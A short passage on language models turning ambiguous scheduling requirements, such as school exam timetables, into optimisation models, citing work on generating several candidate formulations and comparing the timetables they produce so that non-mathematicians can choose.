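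The model can ask the school what it means, or write several formulations and show how their results differ. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* proposes generating a set of candidate formulations because no single one is guaranteed to be reliable. Comparing the resulting timetables can make the choice easier for people who do not read mathematics. For example, a head teacher may not know whether "one exam a day" should be a strict rule until a solver shows that enforcing it would add a week to the exam period.
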